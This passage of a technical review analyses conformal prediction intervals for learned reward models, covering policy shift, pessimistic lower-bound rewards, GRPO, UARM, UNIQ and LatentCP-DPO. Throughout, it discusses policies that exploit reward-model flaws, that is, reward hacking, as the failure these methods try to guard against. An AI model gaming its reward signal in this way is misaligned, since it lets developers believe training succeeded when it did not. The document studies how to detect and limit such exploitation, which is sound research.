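When the shift is measured by total variation distance, coverage falls by at most that distance, as in the earlier bound. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025), which predicts whether a running system will meet its specification, writes the worst-case coverage as g(β) = max(0, β − ε), where β is the calibration level and ε is the limit on the distance. To keep 90 percent coverage when ε is 0.05, the developer calibrates at 95 percent and needs 19 labels. When ε is 0.09, the developer calibrates at 99 percent and needs 99 labels.

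At ε = 0.1 or more, no number of labels gives a finite interval, because episodes that the calibration policy never produced could account for the whole allowed miss rate. The distance is 0.45 in the two-kinds example and 0.25 even for best-of-2, so this version always returns the whole scale for both.

The relevant distance is between the old and new policies' distributions of nonconformity scores, and it can be much smaller than the distance between their distributions of episodes. For example, the new policy might write entirely different responses that are just as easy to judge as the old ones. But the developer needs labels for the new policy's responses to measure the distance between the score distributions, and could use those labels for ordinary calibration instead.

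Choosing the limit is therefore the hard part. Cauchois and colleagues estimate how much future data are likely to shift, and prove that their estimators are consistent. They test the method on image benchmarks, including newly collected versions of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets. Policy training selects for high predicted rewards, while those images weren't chosen for high model scores, so shifts in earlier data could be a poor guide to the next shift.

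The choice of divergence also matters in other applications. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) studies inputs that an attacker has altered slightly. It shows how to express such attacks as a limit on an f-divergence and finds that for most divergences, including KL, the resulting bound is looser than one derived by analyzing the attack directly.

*Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) criticizes using one limit for changes in both inputs and labels, and gets more efficient prediction sets by treating the two separately. This suits policy changes, because the developer can often calculate the change in inputs. Suppose exact weights correct for the new policy, and the expert's changing standards add a total variation distance of at most 0.03 on average. Weighted calibration at 93 percent then guarantees 90 percent coverage, but with 50 labels it lowers the highest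 ratio that permits a finite interval from 5.6 to 3.8. A single limit would have to include the policy's distance of 0.45, which would rule out finite intervals.

Some newer work uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move, on average, to turn one distribution into another. If every error grows by 0.1 points, the Wasserstein distance between the old and new errors is 0.1, even if the two distributions barely overlap. If this distance is at most d points, Markov's inequality implies that at most a share d/t of the errors move by more than t points. The developer can therefore calibrate at a miss rate of α − d/t and add a margin of t to the half-width. For a 90 percent interval with d = 0.1 and t = 2, the developer would calibrate at 95 percent and add 2 points at each end.

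The margin is large even for this small shift, and the method can't handle exploitation. If exploitation moves 45 percent of episodes from errors near 1 point to errors near 5, the average movement is 1.8 points. Even a 10-point margin would then allow an extra miss rate of 18 percent.

Gan and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance for a different purpose, drawing on a 2025 result by Rui Xu and colleagues. Their intervals rely on k observed rewards and a simulated remainder, and an inaccurate simulation reduces coverage by at most

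√(2Lγᵏd),

where L is the highest density of the total reward, γ is the discount factor and d is the largest expected Wasserstein distance between the simulated and true distributions. With L = 0.3, γ = 0.8 and d = 0.1, the bound is 14 percentage points at k = 5. Gan and colleagues prefer this to a total variation bound because it shows how observing more rewards helps. The square root makes it a loose bound when d is small.

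### Widths in the published studies

The table below lists measured coverages and interval widths, all for a target coverage of 90 percent. The last column shows the full range or, for Taufiq and colleagues, the length of an interval that ignores the context.

| Study | Policy shift | Coverage | Interval | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheng and colleagues, summaries | none | 91–94% | 1.15–2.87 points | 4 points |
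| *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* | none | 90% | 3.05 points | 4 points |
| Gupta and Kumar | none | 93–100% | about 3–5 scores | 5 scores |
| Taufiq and colleagues, estimated ratios | none | 90% | 9.1 | 24.1 |
| Same | moderate | 90% | 9.5 | 33.0 |
| Same | largest tested | 91% | 10.0 | 43.1 |
| Gan and colleagues, k = 2 | none | 90% | 8.2 | unbounded |
| Same | action ratios up to 1.5 | 91% | 8.1 | unbounded |
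| Fannjiang and colleagues, 96 labels | strong (λ = 6) | 92% | often the whole observed range | whole observed range |
| Fannjiang and colleagues, 10,000 labels | strong (λ = 7) | 90% | over 17% unbounded | unbounded |

The judge studies show that intervals can cover most of the scale even without a policy change. A policy change would widen them further.

The off-policy studies look more encouraging, but their shifts were mild and their calibration sets large. In the two-state task from Gan and colleagues, the old policy switched states with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.8, and the new one with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.7. This shift changed the average interval length by less than 3 percent. Increasing k from one observed reward to eight had a larger effect, lengthening the off-policy intervals from 7.6 to 9.3 and raising coverage from 87 to 94 percent.

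Gan and colleagues also report better coverage and shorter intervals than the method from Foffano and colleagues on 20-step episodes. However, they ran that method with weights predicted by a regression, which Foffano and colleagues had dropped, so the comparison doesn't show how the two methods would perform with the weights from the original experiments.

Intervals can be much wider when optimization starts with few labels. Prinster and colleagues designed fluorescent proteins over ten rounds, starting with 32 calibration labels and using a neural network as the predictor. Each round chose a protein with probability proportional to e^(5 × predicted brightness). Their weighted method kept coverage above the target when it accounted for the three or four most recent rounds, while the simpler methods lost coverage. But some of its intervals were infinitely wide, including at least a quarter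 of them in some rounds. At the 90 percent level, 32 labels allow a ratio of only about 3.6.

### What makes the intervals narrower

A more accurate predictor narrows the intervals, but disagreement among raters limits how much. Suppose raters' deviations from the average label are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the predictor's errors are also normal and independent of those deviations. If the predictor's errors have a standard deviation of 1, the 90 percent half-width is 2.33. Halving the predictor's errors reduces the half-width to 1.84, and a perfect predictor would reduce it only to 1.64. A better predictor doesn't change which intervals are unbounded.

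Better spread estimates can narrow the intervals for ordinary episodes. In the earlier example, three exploiting episodes with errors of 4, 5 and 6 points widened the interval for ordinary episodes to ±6. Suppose an ensemble's disagreement gives a typical error of 2.5 points for exploiting episodes and 0.75 for ordinary ones. Dividing the exploiting episodes' errors by 2.5 gives scores of 1.6, 2.0 and 2.4. With q = 2.4, the interval for an ordinary episode is ±1.8. This works only if the ensemble's predictions differ on exploiting episodes. Predictors trained on the same labels may all share the flaw, and then the estimated spread is small where the errors are large.

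Limiting the policy change prevents unbounded intervals. Prinster and colleagues capped the probabilities their system used to choose new proteins, and the intervals became finite without losing coverage. In the two-kinds example, with three exploiting episodes among the 50 labels, the new policy could exploit the flaw in up to 29 percent of its episodes before the intervals for those episodes became unbounded. That is far more than most developers would want, so a finite interval is not evidence that a policy change is harmless.

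Labels from the new policy are especially useful. Suppose ten of the 50 labels come from the new policy and 40 from the old one. On average, 14 percent of the labeled episodes then exploit the flaw. If we treat the labels as draws from a mixture of the two policies, the ratio of an exploiting episode falls from 10 to 3.6, and the effective sample size rises from about 10 to 24. Exploiting episodes now get a finite interval for more than 99 percent of calibration sets, up from about 1 percent.

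Those finite intervals can still be very wide. If exploiting errors are spread evenly between 4 and 6 points and ordinary errors are smaller, an interval of constant width needs a half-width of 5.6 points to cover 90 percent of the new policy's labels, however many labels there are. If about 20 of 50 labels were new, the developer would on average have enough exploiting episodes to calibrate the two kinds separately, which would make the intervals for ordinary episodes narrow again. The intervals for exploiting episodes would stay wide until the developer retrained the predictor on some of the new labels. Prinster and colleagues flip a fair coin for each new label to decide whether to use it for calibration or retraining. In their 70-round active-learning tests, the intervals narrowed in later rounds as both sets grew, and coverage stayed on target.

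## Does the lower end of the interval work as a pessimistic reward?

A developer could train the policy on the lower ends of the intervals for predicted rewards. This pessimistic reward is meant to keep the policy away from episodes whose high predictions may be errors. It can do so only if the amount subtracted from the prediction differs among the responses the policy chooses between.

### Subtracting the same amount from every reward

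When intervals have constant width, the lower end is the prediction minus the same q for every episode. If three responses have predicted rewards of 7.2, 6.4 and 8.1 and q is 1.1, their lower ends are 6.1, 5.3 and 7.0, so best-of-n picks the third response whether it ranks by prediction or by lower end.

Training with a KL penalty gives the same result. The optimal policy now makes a response's probability proportional to

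starting probability × e^((score − q)/β) = e^(−q/β) × starting probability × e^(score/β).

The factor e^(−q/β) is the same for all responses, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. The optimal policy is therefore the same as with the unadjusted predictions.

The subtraction doesn't affect common training algorithms either. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which is widely used for language models, samples a group of responses to each prompt. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly the update raises or lowers the probability of that response. Subtracting q from every reward lowers the mean by q and leaves the standard deviation unchanged, so all advantages stay the same.

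A width that depends only on the prompt also has no effect because, as Liu and colleagues note, any part of the reward that depends on the prompt alone cancels when we compare two responses to that prompt. The models in an ensemble may give very different scores to answers to a hard question, such as 4 and 8, yet all score one answer two points higher than another. Only uncertainty about that difference could make the policy more cautious.

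Subtracting q at every time step can change the policy only if episodes vary in length, because longer episodes lose more reward. Suppose a robot can earn a predicted 0.8 points per step for 50 steps, or 1.2 points per step for 20 steps. The totals are 40 and 24, so it prefers the long episode. If q is 0.6, the totals after subtraction are 10 and 12, so it prefers the short one. If q is larger than the typical reward per step, the robot does best by ending the episode as early as possible. Subtracting q favors short episodes whether or not the predictor is uncertain about the long ones.

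### Widths that vary between responses

Dividing each error by an estimated spread u(x) gives a lower end of prediction − q·u(x), and using this as the reward can change the policy. Suppose a plain answer has a predicted reward of 7 and a spread of 0.75, while a heavily formatted one has a predicted reward of 9 and a spread of 2.5. With q = 2.4, their lower ends are 5.2 and 3.0. The plain answer scores higher whenever q is above 2/1.75 ≈ 1.14.

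Calibration sets only the multiplier q, so which responses are penalized most depends on the spread estimate. If every member of an ensemble overrates formatted answers, both answers might have a spread of 0.75. The penalty is then the same for both, and the formatted answer scores higher at every q, even though the intervals have 90 percent coverage under the calibration policy.

Calibration has even less influence with conformalized quantile regression. The lower end is l(x) − q, where l(x) is the fitted lower quantile and q is the same for every response, so training on the lower end is equivalent to training on the uncalibrated quantile.

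Calibrating different kinds of episodes separately is an exception. If q is 1.5 for plain answers and 6 for formatted ones, calibration itself reverses the choice between the two answers above. But the developer must already know that formatting is the weakness and have at least nine labeled answers of each kind.

Nothing in the coverage guarantee makes the conformal multiplier the best one for training. It depends on α, which the developer chooses. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a penalty from the training objective instead. They imagine an adversary who replaces the believed distribution of a response's reward with a worse one, at a cost of β times the KL divergence between the two distributions. The resulting worst-case reward is

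−β × log(average of e^(−reward/β)),

where the average is over the believed distribution. If that distribution is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the formula reduces to μ − σ²/(2β).

At β = 2, the adversary's penalty subtracts 0.14 points for σ = 0.75 and 1.56 points for σ = 2.5. For normal errors, a one-sided 90 percent conformal bound subtracts 1.28σ, which is 0.96 and 3.2 points for the same values of σ. The conformal penalty is larger until σ reaches about 5.1. A stronger KL penalty shrinks the adversary's penalty but leaves the conformal one unchanged. The adversary's penalty isn't the only valid choice either. Hahami and colleagues use the same β for the adversary and for the KL penalty on the policy, but they say that the two could differ.

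Calibration could still help correct the scale of σ. If errors are normal but the calibrated multiplier is 2.56 instead of 1.28, the estimated σ is half its correct size and the variance penalty is a quarter of its correct size. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a penalty weight tuned by trial and error may already compensate for such mistakes, and that calibration becomes essential if β fixes the weight. However, the correction is right for the calibration policy's episodes, and the penalty matters most on the episodes that the new policy adds.

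### Weighted intervals as a penalty

Weighted conformal prediction penalizes departures from the calibration policy, because a response with a higher likelihood ratio gets a wider interval. With 50 labels and a 90 percent level, the lower end falls to the bottom of the reward scale once the ratio reaches about 5.6.

The ratios depend on the policy the developer is trying to find. In best-of-16, a response that scores higher than a share u of the starting policy's responses has a ratio of 16 × u¹⁵. This exceeds 5.6 for the top 7 percent of responses to each prompt, so the lower ends of their intervals drop to the bottom of the scale. A developer who then picks the response with the highest lower end will choose a lower-ranked one. But this selection rule is no longer best-of-16, so the ratios are wrong. If the developer recalculates them, the responses the new rule picks get wide intervals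 because they are now common, and the top responses get narrow ones because they are now rare. The next choice could then return to the top responses.

*Incorporating Explicit Uncertainty Estimates into Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a similar feature of conservative Q-learning, a method for learning from a fixed dataset. The method implicitly penalizes each action by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability in the data, minus 1. This penalty changes with every policy update, unlike one based on a fixed uncertainty estimate. Conformal Policy Control avoids the circular reward by directly constraining the policy's probability ratio.

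### When some of the lower bounds fail

Even if the widths vary in a useful way, 90 percent coverage doesn't mean that the highest of many lower ends is trustworthy. Suppose a model writes 64 candidate responses and each lower bound fails independently with probability 10 percent. The probability that at least one fails is

1 − 0.9⁶⁴ ≈ 99.9 percent,

and on average 6.4 of them fail.

The harm depends on whether the developer picks a response whose bound fails. In the worst case, all 64 responses are equally good and their intervals have the same width. The response with the highest lower end is then the one with the largest overestimate, so its bound fails whenever any of the 64 bounds does, which happens 99.9 percent of the time.

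If response quality varies, some high predictions reflect high true rewards. In the earlier example where the score was the true reward plus an independent error, the true reward of the best-scoring of 64 responses is at or above the calibrated lower bound only about 31 percent of the time.

Halving the score, as in the same example, makes the bound equally reliable at every score. The probability that at least one of 64 bounds fails is still 99.9 percent, but the chosen response's bound fails only 10 percent of the time. A developer would have to verify that the bound is just as reliable for the responses that selection favors, which have the fewest labels.

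### What the theory of pessimism requires

Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, explain why choosing the highest lower bound can work. They start with a simple problem in which each action a has an unknown average reward R(a). Let L(a) be a lower bound on it, let â be the action with the highest lower bound, and let a* be the best action. If the bound for the chosen action holds, then

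R(a*) − R(â) ≤ R(a*) − L(â) ≤ R(a*) − L(a*).

The first step uses L(â) ≤ R(â), and the second uses the fact that no action has a higher lower bound than â. The loss from choosing â is therefore at most the amount by which L underestimates the best action's reward. A very wide interval for an action with little data may do no harm, provided its lower bound is valid. If we choose by the predictions themselves, however, a single chance overestimate can lead us to pick a rarely tried action.

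The argument needs a valid bound for the chosen action, and that choice depends on the data, so the theory usually requires bounds that hold for all actions at once. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) bases its method on an uncertainty estimate that, with high probability, bounds the error for every action simultaneously. In one of the paper's examples, the uncertainty estimate for an action that never occurs in the data is at least as large as the highest possible future reward. A constant-width conformal interval is no wider for such an action than for any other.

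A developer can make conformal bounds hold for 64 candidates at once by dividing the allowed miss rate among them, so that each bound may fail with probability 0.1/64, or about 0.16 percent. If the candidates come from the calibration policy, all 64 bounds hold with probability at least 90 percent. A finite bound at this level requires at least 639 calibration labels, the same number that the limit on the largest likelihood ratio gives for best-of-64. If the errors are normal, each bound subtracts 2.95 standard deviations instead of 1.28.

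This doesn't extend to every response a language model could write, because the number of labels needed grows in proportion to the number of responses. In Jin, Yang and Wang's example, the interval width grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of actions. Going from 1 action to 64 at a 90 percent level makes the intervals about 55 percent wider. Their bounds are for averages of rewards within a known range, which concentrate as data accumulate, whereas conformal prediction assumes nothing about errors that haven't been observed.

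Another difference is that pessimism theory needs a bound on the expected reward, while a conformal interval covers one rater's label. If raters' deviations are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the 90 percent lower bound stays about 1.28 points below the expected reward even with a perfect predictor and unlimited labels, so the loss in the inequality above never shrinks to zero. If raters disagree more about some responses than others, the lower end also steers the policy away from controversial answers, even when their average reward is high and well known.

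For multi-step problems, Jiang and Xie apply the same argument to whole policies. Choosing the policy with the highest valid lower bound requires good coverage of only the policy we want to match, whereas their guarantee without pessimism requires good coverage of every candidate policy. If the data cover the best policy poorly, the chosen policy still does nearly as well as the best one they cover well. Here too, the lower bounds have to hold for all candidate policies.

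### Coverage for every single episode

Lower bounds with exact conditional coverage would remain 90 percent reliable for any episode that a fixed policy might favor. Without further assumptions, we can have them only in a trivial form. Angelopoulos and colleagues state that if a procedure guarantees conditional coverage of 1 − α for every distribution of the data, its set for any episode x must contain any possible label y with probability at least 1 − α. This result holds for distributions in which no single episode has positive probability.

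On a scale from 0 to 10, a 90 percent interval must therefore have an expected length of at least 9. Setting y = 0 shows that, for every episode, the interval must contain 0 at least 90 percent of the time, so its lower end is at the bottom of the scale at least that often. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) shows that the expected length is infinite on an unbounded scale.

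Suppose the calibration policy uses an exploit once in a million episodes. A set of 50 labels contains an example of it with probability 0.005 percent. The data therefore almost always look the same whether the exploit earns a 9 or a 0, so a procedure that covers the true label in both cases must include both values in its interval. The same reasoning applies to a small neighborhood of any episode, because we can't tell in advance where the exploits are. Marginal coverage can hold even if the interval misses such a rare case, but after training the exploit may make up half of the new policy's episodes.

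*Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) notes that even relaxed versions of conditional coverage are difficult to achieve, and that similar impossibility results hold for the conditional mean and median, so predicting the expected reward instead of the label doesn't avoid the problem. Local estimates can reach conditional coverage as the sample grows if the distribution of labels changes smoothly between similar episodes. But that assumption rules out a sudden drop from a 9 to a 0 between similar episodes, which is what makes exploits dangerous.

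### Coverage after selection

A less ambitious goal is coverage for the episodes that a particular rule selects. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) calls this selection-conditional coverage:

P(label in interval | the rule selected this episode) ≥ 1 − α.

It can also condition on more detail, such as how many episodes the rule selected or exactly which ones.

The fix is to compare a selected episode only with calibration episodes that the rule would have selected in its place. Suppose a developer keeps the top tenth of a large pool of episodes by predicted reward, and the pool and the calibration set come from the same policy. The rule would have selected about 5 of the 50 calibration episodes. Their errors are a fair guide to the errors of the selected episodes, but a finite 90 percent interval needs at least nine such episodes, which requires about 90 labeled calibration episodes in total.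 If the rule selects one episode in 64, the total rises to about 576.

For best-of-n, the developer can use the labels more efficiently by drawing 64 responses to each of 50 new prompts and having the expert label only the winners. If the selection rule was fixed beforehand, the winner for the next prompt is exchangeable with the 50 labeled winners, so the ordinary procedure gives an interval with 90 percent coverage for that winner.

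Both methods give valid intervals for responses that the rule has already chosen. If the developer uses the new intervals to choose again, both the selection and the relevant group of calibration episodes change.

### Giving uncertain responses less weight

UARM, Pan and colleagues' method, uses the interval's width to reduce a response's influence on training instead of subtracting from its reward. In their example, a prompt asks for a brief tip, and the useful answer scores 8 while the repetitive one scores 20, in a group of four with a mean of 9. GRPO gives the useful answer an advantage of −0.15 and the repetitive one an advantage of +1.66, so training moves the policy away from the useful answer and toward the repetitive one.

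UARM treats the reward as a true value plus noise and works as follows.

1. Convert the width of each response's interval into a noise variance.
2. Subtract the group's average noise variance from the variance of its predicted rewards. The remainder is the signal variance, with a small positive number added so that it never reaches zero.
3. Divide each reward's distance from the mean by the signal's standard deviation, then multiply it by signal variance / (signal variance + that response's noise variance).

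A response with a very wide interval gets a weight near zero, so the repetitive answer would have little direct effect. But the weight is never negative, so any response that scores above the group's mean still gets a positive advantage, however uncertain the prediction. The weight also reduces the penalty on uncertain responses with low scores, whereas a pessimistic reward would increase it.

The method also leaves the group's mean unweighted. In the example, the repetitive answer still raises the mean to 9, so the useful answer gets a negative advantage.

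The conversion in step 1 is wrong as printed. For normal noise, a 90 percent interval extends 1.645 standard deviations to each side of the mean, so its full width is 3.29 standard deviations. Pan and colleagues divide the full width by 1.645 instead of 3.29, which doubles the estimated standard deviation and quadruples the estimated noise variance.

The error affects more than the overall scale. If the predicted rewards in a group have a variance of 5 and the true noise variance is 1 for every response, the signal variance is 4 and each weight is 0.8. The printed formula gives a noise variance of 4, which reduces the signal variance to 1 and each weight to 0.2. After the division in step 3, the advantages are 89 percent of GRPO's with the correct formula and 45 percent with the printed one. With either formula, all advantages in the group shrink by the same factor, so equal widths again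 leave the relative advantages unchanged.

The published tests cover prediction on three fixed datasets. Pan and colleagues ranked the test responses by each method's uncertainty estimates and measured prediction accuracy on the half with the lowest uncertainty. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the labels that the predictions explain.

| Dataset | Random half | Best other method | UARM |
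|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.357 | 0.527 | 0.543 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.563 | 0.770 | 0.794 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.850 | 0.955 | 0.985 |

UARM also had a lower mean squared error on PKU-SafeRLHF, at 0.013 compared with 0.042 for the best other method. These gains suggest that UARM's interval widths help identify reliable predictions, although a better underlying predictor would also improve the metric. Split conformal prediction, which in its basic form gives every response the same interval width, scored 0.378 on HelpSteer, close to random selection.

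According to the paper's abstract, UARM reduces reward hacking and improves downstream alignment quality. But the paper reports no results from trained policies, and its limitations section leaves broader tests of online training to future work. The theorem on conditional coverage can't replace such results, because it applies only in large samples and assumes that the learned quantiles approach the true ones.

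### Calibrated and uncalibrated penalties

*UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) trains policies with a conformal quantity in offline reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from a fixed dataset. The rewards in the data are known, but the method has to estimate the value of each state, meaning the total future reward from there. UNIQ builds on implicit Q-learning (IQL), which uses a single setting to control how optimistic its value estimates are.

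UNIQ trains an ensemble of value networks and measures their disagreement σ(s) in each state s. On held-out data, it measures how much each state's estimated value differs from the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. It uses a conformal quantile of these differences, q, as a typical error size. Where σ(s)/q is high, UNIQ uses a less optimistic setting. It also subtracts κσ(s) from the value of the next state, where κ is a penalty weight.

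That subtraction resembles a lower bound, but it uses the uncalibrated disagreement and a weight set by hand. The conformal quantile affects only the choice of optimism, and Upadhyay describes it there as a global rescaling, not a guarantee for each state. The guarantee applies to the differences between successive values, so it doesn't establish how often σ(s) exceeds q.

On nine simulated walking tasks, UNIQ averaged 85.2 over three runs, and IQL's published average is 81.6. A score near 100 corresponds to an expert policy. EDAC and ReBRAC, which need more memory, have published averages of 92.9 and 89.7. κ was 0 on two tasks and 0.5 on the other seven, and Upadhyay describes choosing it with the same held-out data used to set q. Some of UNIQ's advantage over IQL could therefore come from tuning.

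A smaller experiment on four tasks, with one run per setting, compares calibrated and raw disagreement.

| Setting | Hopper, replay data | Walker, medium data | Average of four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated, κ = 0 | 58.1 | 82.5 | 57.7 |
| Calibrated, κ = 0.5 | 47.5 | 77.4 | 54.5 |
| Calibrated, κ = 1 | 13.7 | 77.4 | 48.0 |
| Calibrated, κ = 2 | 16.7 | 69.8 | 45.3 |
| Raw disagreement, κ = 1 | 16.1 | 72.3 | 45.2 |

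According to the main text, calibration raised the score on the hopper replay task from 16.1 to 59.3. But the first score is for κ = 1 and the second is for κ = 0. At κ = 1, calibration slightly lowered the score on that task and raised the four-task average by 2.8 points. With only one run per setting, we can't tell whether such a difference is reliable. The size of the penalty mattered more than calibration, and the average was highest with no penalty.

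The hopper scores are also hard to reconcile with the main results, where the full method averages 101.6 over three runs. In the comparison, the full method scored 59.3 with the same κ and one of the same random seeds. If that run was one of the three, the other two would have had to average almost 123. A shorter comparison run could explain the gap, because scores on this task rise sharply only after about 700,000 training steps. But Upadhyay lists only one training length, a million steps.

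Penalties can work well without conformal calibration. Yu and colleagues trained a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses. The network's error is large for atypical responses, so subtracting a multiple of it from the predicted reward gives a pessimistic score. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when they used different scores to choose among 512 responses.

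| Chosen by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Hard reasoning problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted reward | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Predicted reward minus penalty | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Lowest penalty alone | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

The network was trained only on GSM8K responses. On the other two datasets, picking the most typical response and ignoring the reward model worked best, so using the reward model made results worse there, even with the penalty.

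In a separate comparison on GSM8K, accuracy at 512 responses rose from 71.2 percent without a penalty to 81.0 percent when the penalty's mixing weight was 0.8. With a penalty based on reproducing a random network's features, accuracy never exceeded 74.9 percent. The gains depended on a suitable weight and a good measure of uncertainty. A conformal procedure could have supplied the weight, but Yu and colleagues did not test this, so their results don't show whether it would have given a value close to 0.8.

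### Optimizing for the worst plausible rewards

LatentCP-DPO uses sets of possible reward differences instead of the lower end of each response's interval, so it doesn't penalize uncertainty that all responses to a prompt share. The method modifies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In DPO, a response's implicit reward is β times the log of the ratio of its new probability to its starting probability. Let z be the implicit reward of response B minus that of A.

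Ordinary DPO increases z without limit for a pair in which the rater chose B. LatentCP-DPO instead maximizes the expected log likelihood of a preference under the worst reward difference in its set. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.02, a conformal set that contains only "B preferred" implies a preference probability of at least 0.8. In the worst case for a positive z, the probability is exactly 0.8, and the objective is

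0.8 × log P(z) + 0.2 × log(1 − P(z)), where P(z) is the Bradley-Terry probability for a reward gap of z.

This is highest at P(z) = 0.8, or z ≈ 1.39. The method keeps the direction of the preference but stops strengthening it once it reaches the smallest difference the set allows. If the conformal set contains both outcomes, the worst case is always the opposite of what the policy prefers, so the objective is highest at z = 0.

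Stopping at an implicit reward difference of 1.39 still lets the policy change a lot. With β = 0.1, the odds of B against A have by then increased by a factor of 4¹⁰, or about a million.

Liu and colleagues tested the method with an 8-billion-parameter model on rankings of six responses, using three random seeds and 3,000 test prompts. To compare the trained models, they built conformal sets of plausible rankings from each model's implicit rewards. At the same target coverage, LatentCP-DPO's sets were on average 2.78 percent smaller than ordinary DPO's. LatentCP-DPO ordered 66.6 percent of response pairs correctly, compared with 66.5 percent for both DPO and a method that weights comparisons by the conformal reliability of the responses.

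This test used loose settings, α = 0.3 and γ = 0.2. The reward sets therefore have a guarantee of only 70 percent, and they include any rewards that give the conformal set a probability of at least one third. Equal rewards for all six responses make the 720 possible rankings equally likely, so the reward set still includes equal rewards if the conformal set contains 240 or more rankings.

The method trains on prompts and responses without preference labels, which are cheap to collect, but adding more of them doesn't remove all of the error. Liu and colleagues construct a comparison problem in which, with positive probability, the policy's shortfall from the optimum is at least a constant times

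d/n + (1 − 2γ/α)² × (γ + 1/m),

where d measures the complexity of the policy class, n is the number of unlabeled examples and m is the number of calibration labels. More unlabeled examples shrink only the first term. With more calibration labels, the γ in the second term still remains.

The bias appears in the earlier example, where 80 percent of raters prefer B in every pair and at most a tenth of the pairs can get a one-outcome set. For the other pairs, the objective pulls the policy toward indifference, even though the true reward difference is 1.39.

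In simulations with known rewards, the shortfall shrank as Liu and colleagues added unlabeled examples, then leveled off above zero. The conformal sets still helped. When the researchers let the worst case range over every possible distribution of rankings, instead of using the sets to limit it, the shortfall was larger at every sample size and leveled off at a higher value.
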